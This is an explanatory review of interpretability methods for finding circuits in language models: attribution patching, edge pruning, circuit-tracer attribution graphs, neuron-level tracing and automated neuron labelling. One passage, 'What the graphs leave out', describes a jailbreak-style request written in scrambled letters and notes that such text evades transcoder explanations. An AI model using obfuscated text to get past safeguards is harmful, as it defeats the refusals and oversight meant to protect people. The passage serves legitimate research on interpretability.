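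EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the true effects than EAP's did and ranked the few most important edges better, though its estimates of individual effects were not consistently more accurate. The experiments also weaken the earlier evidence for EAP. EAP's circuits shared most of their nodes with manual circuits, but some were still unfaithful, because a circuit can fail if it lacks one essential edge.

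### AtP* and saturated attention

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied the same approximation for nodes instead of edges. They rank nodes by estimated effect, then patch the highest-ranked ones to measure their true effects. This reveals which nodes were overestimated. Underestimated nodes are a more serious problem because finding them could require patching every node, and Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt. The team found two common causes of underestimation and corrected both in a method called AtP*.

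One cause of error is saturated attention. An attention head converts its query–key matches into weights that add up to 1, and when one position has nearly all the weight, small changes in the match hardly affect it. For example, if the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for a match score s, and patching the query changes s from 6 to 0, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5. The slope at s = 6 is about 0.0025, so a linear estimate predicts a fall of 0.015, about 3% of the true change.

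AtP* avoids this error by computing the new attention weights exactly and applying the linear estimate only to what follows:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a contains the head's attention weights on the clean prompt and a′ the weights after the query or key has changed. Recomputing the weights for every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation, which can occur when a node raises the metric directly but lowers it through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. A 10% error that makes the indirect effect −0.99 reduces the estimate to 0.01. To break up the cancellation, AtP* recomputes the estimates once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then averages their absolute values. This needs one extra backward pass per layer.

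Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes, including checks, that each method needed to find the nodes with the largest true effects. Ordinary attribution patching was more efficient than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of nodes, and AtP* was more efficient still. The attention correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention nodes. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so correcting for it helped less when the team averaged over many prompts. They also provide a statistical check that patches random subsets of the low-ranked nodes and sets an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. Most of the tests used a single pair of prompts because measuring the true effects takes so much computation.

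### Learning which edges to keep

Attribution methods score each edge separately, assuming the rest of the model is intact. But a circuit has to work when nearly everything else is corrupted, so the highest-scoring edges may not work well together. A second family of methods learns which parts to keep, optimizing the whole selection at once. Subnetwork Probing does this for components, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to edges.

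Edge Pruning gives each edge its own mask value w. The input to node v becomes

x_v = Σ_u [ w_uv · z_u + (1 − w_uv) · z′_u ]

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes u. A value of 1 passes on the clean activation, 0 passes on the corrupted one, and values in between blend them. As in Conmy and colleagues' version of Subnetwork Probing, training balances a low KL divergence against a penalty on masks that stay on, and the method then rounds the values. Early versions had trouble removing enough edges, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second mask for each node that can switch off all its outgoing edges at once.

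They compared the method with ACDC and EAP in GPT-2 Small, using a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit in the table omits about 96.6% of the edges, and each run used one H100 GPU. A lower KL divergence is better.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
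| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Guessing at random between the two names gives a KL divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits are worse than guessing at this size. Edge Pruning takes about the same time on both datasets because the team fixed the number of training steps. The three methods were much closer on the simpler tasks (IOI with one template, and choosing "he" or "she"). The comparison does not include EAP-IG.

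The largest model they analysed was CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges in this graph. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". The team ran Edge Pruning once with written instructions in the prompt and once with three solved examples. The instruction circuit had 1,041 edges and 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The solved-example circuit had 1,464 edges and 87.25% accuracy, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, and each performed fairly well on the other's prompts, which suggests that the model uses partly the same mechanism for both formats.

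The circuits match the model somewhat less closely than their accuracy suggests. Each gave the same answer as the full model on only 90–91% of the prompts in its own format, so it answered some prompts correctly that the model got wrong. The search also needed 32 H100 GPUs. Each node needs its own blend of earlier outputs instead of a shared residual stream, so the program has to keep all those outputs in memory separately. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of the resulting circuit by hand and say that fully interpreting even a circuit this sparse remains difficult.

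### Methods that need only clean prompts

All the methods so far need a corrupted version of every prompt, which users have to design for each new task. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replace the corrupted activations with random noise during the search. The output h of a component becomes

λ · h + (1 − λ) · ε

where ε is noise with the same mean and variance as that component's activations across a batch of prompts. Each component, or each edge in the edge version, has its own weight λ. Training keeps the output close to the full model's while a second term rewards adding noise, and the components with the highest λ form the circuit. The name refers to the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping only the information needed to predict a result.

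The user's choice of prompts still affects which components the method can find. If a component produces the same output on every prompt in the batch, the noise has no variance, so replacing the output changes nothing. A batch built from one template will therefore hide components that respond only to that template's wording, much as a corrupted prompt with the same wording would.

Bian and colleagues report that, when selecting attention heads, IBCircuit matched the manual IOI circuit better than the methods they compared it with, but ACDC did better on Greater-Than. They suggest that Greater-Than is harder for their method because it has many correct answers. When selecting edges, IBCircuit found better circuits than ACDC and EAP on both tasks. The largest model they tried was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 2.2 million edges. On that model, IBCircuit achieved a higher logit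 difference than EAP for circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges. They still used corrupted prompts to evaluate the circuits, so a user without any would need another way to check the result.

Contextual decomposition also works without corrupted prompts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adapts this older technique to transformers as CD-T. It splits each activation into a part that comes from the component under study and a part from everything else, then tracks both through the later layers to see how much of the first part reaches the output. It uses only forward passes, so it needs no gradients. Multiplying by a weight matrix keeps the two parts exactly separate, but where the model multiplies activations together, the method needs a rule for dividing the result between them. Seth and colleagues describe their own rule for some newer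 MLP designs as an approximation.

### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose heads A and B both detect a repeated name, and the metric is min(a + b, 1), where a and b are their outputs. Both outputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching A alone leaves the metric at min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, so A appears to have no effect, and the same is true of B. Patching both lowers the metric from 1 to 0. Exact patching of one head at a time misses both heads, and EAP also misses them because the metric's gradient is zero at a + b = 2.

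Other methods do somewhat better on this example. EAP-IG moves both heads from corrupted to clean together. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each head scores −0.5 in the limit of many steps, and the two scores add up to the joint effect. Edge Pruning would tend to keep only one head, because the second adds a penalty without improving the output, so the resulting circuit would be faithful but incomplete.

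In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) show how the backup heads in the IOI circuit distort such scores. Ordinary patching gave the name movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, which reverses their actual roles. The team repeated the test while holding some later components at their clean values so they could not compensate for the patch. Averaged over many choices of which components to hold, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

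Testing every possible set of heads would take far too long, so the team developed JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets are worth testing. Each attention head has a trainable value that determines how likely the method is to select it. At each step, JuntaLearner draws several sets of heads, patches each set as a whole and measures how much the logit difference falls. It then raises the values of heads that appear in sets with large effects. The sets start large so that a main head and its backup are likely to appear together. They shrink during training to separate the heads that matter from those selected alongside them. JuntaLearner ranks the heads by the gradients it recorded during training.

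The experiments covered GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and keeping track of objects in a story. The removal score measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is patched. The specificity score subtracts the average damage to other tasks, so a circuit made of general-purpose heads scores poorly. All scores are averages over circuits of different sizes, weighted towards small ones, and higher is better.

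| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one configuration per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner clearly outperforms the two gradient methods, but it leads exact patching by at most 0.01. The choice of ranking method for the heads has a larger effect. The table ranks the other methods' heads by signed score, which puts heads that oppose the right answer last. Ranking by absolute score instead lowers exact patching's removal score from 0.64 to 0.56. With separate settings for each task, JuntaLearner reached 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but the team chose those settings by their results on the same measures, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

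Holding other components at their clean values corrected the IOI example, but in these experiments it lowered all three scores on GPT-2 Small and Llama and improved only specificity on Qwen3. Starting with large sets improved every score on all three models, compared with training on single heads throughout. The method is also faster than exact patching on large models, because the number of passes does not depend on the number of heads. On the slowest task with Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used only attention heads in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about redundancy among MLPs or individual edges.

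### One search policy for many behaviours

Every method so far starts from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) tries to train a search procedure once and reuse it. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called a policy, learns from rewards which actions to take. The policy starts with a graph of GPT-2 Small and at each step either cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cuts all the edges out of one node, or stops. One forward pass then measures how faithful the remaining circuit is. The reward increases as the circuit gets smaller but drops sharply if faithfulness falls below a target.

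The full graph has too many edges for the policy to handle, so EAP-IG first reduces it to the 3,000 highest-scoring ones. Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours: four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. He then applied it without further training to seven others, including completing acronyms, solving simple syllogisms and naming capitals. Faithfulness here is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the divergence with every edge cut, so the full model scores 1.

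The policy did best on the "he" or "she" task, with a faithfulness of 0.997 and 628 edges. It scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on capitals, multiple choice and the two syllogism tasks. A short round of extra training on each behaviour raised these four scores to between 0.89 and 0.95 and reduced one syllogism circuit from 1,175 edges to 290. Policies trained from scratch on a single behaviour for more than twice as long usually kept more edges, with a median of 1.65 times as many. This is the best evidence that the policy learned something general about pruning.

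Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would not appear in a circuit of the same size built from the top EAP-IG scores. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as the EAP-IG circuit.

Even so, ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours where Khadka compared the two methods. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 84 edges and the policy kept 464, although the policy's circuit was slightly more faithful. The policy used about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, while ACDC used between 3,400 and 20,000, averaging about 8,300. But training the policy took about 600,000 passes, so it would have to be applied to roughly 100 behaviours before it saved any computation. With the extra training, it would never save any, because that training takes another 40,000 passes per behaviour, more than ACDC needs for the whole search.

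Relying on EAP-IG also limits which circuits the policy can find. Khadka left out induction because the starting set needed about 16,000 edges to contain a faithful circuit in GPT-2 Small, too many for the policy to search. He suggests training a second model to predict how each cut would affect faithfulness, which might let the policy search the whole graph without running GPT-2 at every step.

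## circuit-tracer: a public library for tracing features

Given one prompt, the open-source library circuit-tracer draws a graph of the features that led to the model's next token. Most of the methods described so far instead return a graph of attention heads and MLP layers, which shows where a behaviour happens but explains little about how. For example, a model should complete the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A search might show that an MLP layer halfway through the model matters, but not whether that layer contributes "Texas", "a capital city comes next" or both, because every layer has many unrelated functions. Single neurons are smaller units, but most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

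### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers find features by training a network called a sparse dictionary. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper that introduces the library, give the general form:

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is a vector of d activations from the model, and z holds the activations of n features, where n is often 32 times d or more. The function f sets negative values to zero, and training limits how many features are active at once. Each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature contributes when it is active, and ĥ is the sum of these contributions. Training minimizes the difference between ĥ and a target. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and check which output tokens it makes more likely.

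A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Thousands of nonlinear neurons separate an SAE feature before an MLP from one after it, so researchers can only estimate the effect of the first feature on the second. A transcoder replaces those neurons. Its features write directly to the residual stream, and features in later layers read from it, so their direct effects on each other are much easier to calculate.

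### Sparse Feature Circuits

In early work on circuits of SAE features, Huben and colleagues measured the effect of each active feature by setting it to zero and rerunning the model, which takes one forward pass per feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built an automated pipeline that estimates these effects with gradients, which is faster but less accurate. For a feature with activation v on the clean prompt and v′ on the corrupted one, the score is

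score = (v − v′) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂v

where L is the metric and the sum runs over m values of the activation between v′ and v. The formula resembles the one for EAP-IG, except that it moves the feature's own activation step by step instead of blending the input embeddings. The pipeline keeps the features with the highest scores. It treats whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct as an additional node and keeps that too if its score is high enough.

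Marks and colleagues used the circuits to make classifiers generalize better. In their procedure, called SHIFT, a person inspects the features that a classifier relies on and ablates those irrelevant to the task. They also ran the pipeline without supervision and found thousands of circuits for behaviours that software had selected. With ACDC and the attribution methods, the user chooses the behaviour.

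### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind circuit-tracer, which was developed at Anthropic. The method replaces SAEs with transcoders and analyses one prompt at a time, producing an attribution graph for each. The paper applies it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

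ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) · a_k

where a_k holds the activations of the features at layer k. An ordinary per-layer transcoder tends to produce long chains in which a concept passes through several near-identical features. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path ran through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but if the model itself builds up the concept over several layers, the graph hides that. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

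Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In tests on text where the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model chose the same token about half the time. Small errors in early layers add up in later ones, so the replacement model is too inaccurate to stand in for the original.

The team therefore builds a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and add the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction to the replacement model as a constant. They also freeze two quantities at the values recorded in that run: the attention pattern, meaning how much each head attends to each position, and the normalization denominator, which the model divides the residual stream by to keep its scale steady before a component uses it. The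 local model's output on this prompt then matches the original's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With those quantities frozen, every direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) measures how well the vectors that s writes match the vector that t reads, after any frozen attention heads have carried them between positions. Suppose s has an activation of 2 and writes (1.0, 0.5), and t reads (0.8, −0.4). Then w = 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6, and the edge weight is 1.2. The weights of all edges into t add up to its input. One backward pass from t gives all of them, and because the slopes are constant, the result is exact for the local model, whereas EAP's scores are approximations.

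Besides features, the graph contains the prompt's tokens, the most likely output tokens, and error nodes. An error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. It has edges to later nodes but no incoming edges.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If N is the matrix of these shares, then

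N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

adds up the influence along paths of every length. For example, suppose the output "Austin" gets 80% of its input from feature B and 20% from feature A. B gets 75% of its input from A and 25% from an error node, and A gets all of its input from the token "Dallas". The influence of A on the output is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and that of the error node is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence. At the default setting, it typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes and name them.

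In this example, 80% of the influence on the output comes from the prompt and 20% from errors. Ameisen and colleagues call the prompt's share the replacement score. On one sample prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 for per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

### Testing a graph by changing features

A graph describes the local replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, researchers change a feature's activation, insert the result into the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Hanna and colleagues did this for the Dallas prompt in Google's Gemma-2 2B, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests that the model first retrieves the state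 and then its capital. A second graph, for the same question about Oakland, contained features for California.

If the Texas features determine which state's capital the model names, replacing them with the California features should change the answer. The team multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, in layers 16 to 21. The most likely next word changed from "Austin" (probability 0.441) to "Sacramento" (0.303), and the probability of "Austin" fell to 0.087. This is good evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state. However, these activations are far outside their normal range, so the test shows that the features can control the answer but not how much the answer normally depends on them.

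Other predictions hold less well. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has parallel paths. One combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5", while others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit of 95 and taken the last digit from 9+9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

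The team also checked many features at once and found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well with the measured effect of ablating it (a rank correlation of 0.72). Changes had similar effects in the original model and the local one after one layer, but the effects diverged considerably over further layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole supernodes and reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These tests are better evidence for the outline of a mechanism than for individual edges.

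### From research method to public tool

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of circuit-tracer on 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library during Anthropic's fellowship programme, with two of the method's developers as mentors. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, where users can produce and share graphs without writing code. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) have since collaborated to replicate and extend the method.

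To use the library, a person names a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. The library does not train transcoders, but it covers the rest of the process:

1. It computes the attribution graph, starting from the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.
2. It prunes the graph and opens it in a browser, where the user can inspect features, name them and group them into supernodes.
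3. It runs the model with chosen features changed, either for one token or while the model writes a longer text. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Spanish features after the start of a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, Gemma-2 continued it in English.

Unlike the earlier tools, circuit-tracer doesn't require a corrupted prompt, a dataset or a metric. It can also start from a logit difference.

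Memory was the main obstacle to releasing such a tool, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. The library keeps the decoder matrices on disk and loads them only when needed, so it uses about as much GPU memory as running the model alone. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes for Gemma-2 2B, which a free Google Colab session provides, and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source code for feature circuits had reached 2 billion.

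They report that more memory makes tracing faster and that longer prompts make it slower because they have more active features. The library limits how many features it traces. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 lists defaults of 7,500 features and 256 per batch, or about 30 batches of backward passes per graph.

The library began with Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. According to the PyPI page, which belongs to a copy of the project uploaded by a contributor, it now supports these models:

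| Model | Parameters | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | per-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | cross-layer |

Gemma-3 requires an experimental version of the software that is slower and uses more memory. Neuronpedia also accepts graphs made with other tools. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced support for another kind of transcoder, trained at Meta, which keeps a fixed number of features active. They also listed a community program that looks for recurring patterns of connections in the graphs.

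### What the graphs leave out

An explanation stops wherever it reaches an error node. Ameisen and colleagues used a request spelled in scrambled letters to ask Haiku for password-stealing software. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders probably do worst on text unlike their training data, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use such text. Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, with diminishing returns.

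Freezing attention also prevents the graphs from explaining why heads attend where they do. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because induction heads attend to what followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output, whereas earlier patching methods could explain why the heads attended there. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer to the letter B without showing how Haiku identified option B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as essentially useless in many such cases. Their interventions also hold attention fixed, so these can't explain the attention patterns either.

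Attention is difficult to explain because a head compares a query with a key, so the cause is always a pair of features. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features. The research group OpenMOSS extended the method by also replacing the attention layers with sparse units. For each unit, the graph lists the features, and pairs of features, that made it attend from one position to another. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues added these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B to Neuronpedia.

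The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can cause an answer. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answers a question about a known person, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". This comparison relies on matched prompts, which the method otherwise avoids.

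Each graph covers one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into an account of a whole task. This is hard partly because features are often narrower than the concepts researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also tried to use the transcoder's weights directly to calculate connections that hold for every prompt, but many of the strongest connections were meaningless because they linked features that are never active together. The approach worked well for two-digit addition, where the team could restrict the analysis to features active on those problems.

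The library works only with models for which someone has trained transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this training takes a lot of resources up front, but argue that researchers can reuse the transcoders for every graph they later make. Because cross-layer transcoders are harder to train, most of the larger supported models have only per-layer ones, which explained less of the output in the Anthropic comparison. Ameisen and colleagues add that the rest of the method also works with per-layer transcoders or even plain neurons.

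### Tracing neurons without a dictionary

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) argues that plain neurons work much better as units for circuits than researchers had assumed. An MLP layer computes an activation for each neuron, then multiplies these activations by a matrix that mixes them into the layer's output. Earlier comparisons of neurons with SAEs used the entries of that output. Using the activations instead produced circuits about 100 times smaller.

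The remaining improvement came from RelP, an attribution method that Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time. Like EAP, it multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it computes the gradient with the nonlinear parts of the model frozen:

score = (v − v′) · ∂L_frozen/∂v

For example, many newer models use the function SiLU(x) = x · σ(x) in their MLPs, where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 3, σ(x) is about 0.953 and SiLU(x) is 2.86. The slope there is 1.088, so a linear estimate of the effect of reducing x to zero gives 3.26, which is 14% too high. RelP treats 0.953 as a constant and gets 3 × 0.953 = 2.86, the correct value. RelP also freezes attention patterns and normalization. Where the model multiplies two signals a and b, RelP halves the gradient, because the full gradient would attribute the whole product to each signal, for a total of 2ab.

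Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced all other MLP activations with their averages, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour. The neuron circuits performed as well as circuits of SAE features, without training a dictionary or using error nodes. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Neurons still outperformed the mixed outputs when the team traced circuits without corrupted prompts.

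The researchers then repeated the state-capital study with 50 questions. On the Dallas prompt, RelP selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. For most of the 50 questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

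This contradicts the Anthropic team's finding that transcoders clearly outperform neurons. Arora and colleagues object that the Anthropic comparison selected neurons by how active they were rather than by their attribution scores. But they measured neurons against SAEs, and their evidence on cross-layer transcoders comes from repeating case studies. They also measure how few neurons a circuit needs, which is weak evidence that a person can understand those neurons. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. In a test of the connections, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

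*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP on Pythia-1B to choose candidate neurons before testing them by intervention. RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. The method that needs less compute would therefore have worked about as well for choosing candidates in this case.

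### Training models to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the model instead of the tracing method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models similar to GPT-2 but forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few dozen others instead of thousands. For each of a set of simple tasks, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still perform the task.

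One task is to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses five channels of the residual stream, two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects quotation marks, and the other distinguishes single from double. The attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit still works when the team removes the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. The same circuit applies to every prompt for this task, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt. For harder tasks, such as tracking a variable's type, the team could give only partial explanations.

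At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but the team has not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-2 Small has about 124 million. Sparse models also take so much compute to train and run that the team considers it unlikely anyone will ever train a frontier model this way.

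The method therefore explains new models built for the purpose, while circuit-tracer works on models that people already use. Gao and colleagues report preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an existing dense one, and they suggest extracting sparse circuits from dense models as one way to avoid the compute needed to train sparse models. Neuronpedia now hosts a viewer for the MLP layers of Gao and colleagues' Python model. Lin and colleagues advise researchers to use the viewer with caution because nobody has fully validated it.

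## Automatic labels: language models that describe neurons and features

A circuit-finding tool returns a set of parts but doesn't explain what each one does. Researchers have mostly worked that out by hand, which is slow. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) counts 1,182 features in Gemma-2 2B's graph for the Dallas question and cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take about a year of full-time work. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to do this, at first for single neurons and more recently for whole graphs.

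### Writing an explanation and scoring it

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL. The process has three steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 receives the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "names of capital cities".
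2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and gives the explanation a score.

The usual score is the correlation

r = Σ (a_i − ā)(p_i − p̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (p_i − p̄)² )

where a_i is the real activation on token i, p_i is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

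Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. They also improved with more capable explainer models, though GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. The method worked less well on neurons in larger models. OpenAI adds that some neurons may be impossible to describe briefly, or may represent concepts that people have no words for.

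A high score can also be misleading, because it depends on which texts the program uses for the comparison. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to European capitals and weakly to days of the week, and GPT-4 labels it "capital cities". The numbers below are invented.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 10 |
| Rome | 9 | 10 |
| Madrid | 8 | 10 |
| visited | 0 | 0 |
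| hotel | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 3 | 0 |
| Friday | 3 | 0 |
| Lima | 0 | 10 |
| table | 0 | 0 |

The top six rows come from the texts with the strongest activations, and on these the label scores 0.99. On the bottom four it scores −0.58, because it misses the days of the week and wrongly includes Lima. The score over all ten tokens is still 0.72, because the large activations dominate the correlation. This matters for circuits because a neuron can contribute to a behaviour even when it is only weakly active. Someone tracing how a model handles "The meeting is on Monday" would find this neuron in the graph and wrongly conclude from its label that the model was representing capitals.

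A good explanation score also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Birardi and Paulo cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that explanations of sparse autoencoder features can score about as well on a randomly initialized transformer as on a trained one.

### The dispute over neurons with one meaning

The low scores of 2023 fitted the common view that most neurons are polysemantic. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had launched OpenAI's automated interpretability work and is now at Goodfire, challenged that view in an essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He used current AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. According to the Hindustan Times, he had managed to interpret 1.7% of neurons in 2023.

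Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image model. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks this neuron detects pointed, V-like shapes, though researchers had long taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. The neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He argues that most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's original meaning branches out during training. One language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If he is right, superposition is not the main reason neurons looked so hard to interpret.

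The two GPT-2 XL percentages come from different tests. The 2023 project automatically scored every neuron on how well predictions from a short explanation matched its activations. The 1.7% figure would be about 5,200 neurons, several times as many as scored at least 0.8, so it presumably uses a lower cut-off. The 2026 figure is the share of neurons that a person, using much better tools, judged to have one main meaning. A neuron with one main meaning and a few odd extra ones can meet that standard and still score badly on prediction. Sampling error matters less, since with 500 neurons it is only about 4 percentage points either way. Scoring the new labels with the old test would show how much of the increase reflects better explanations.

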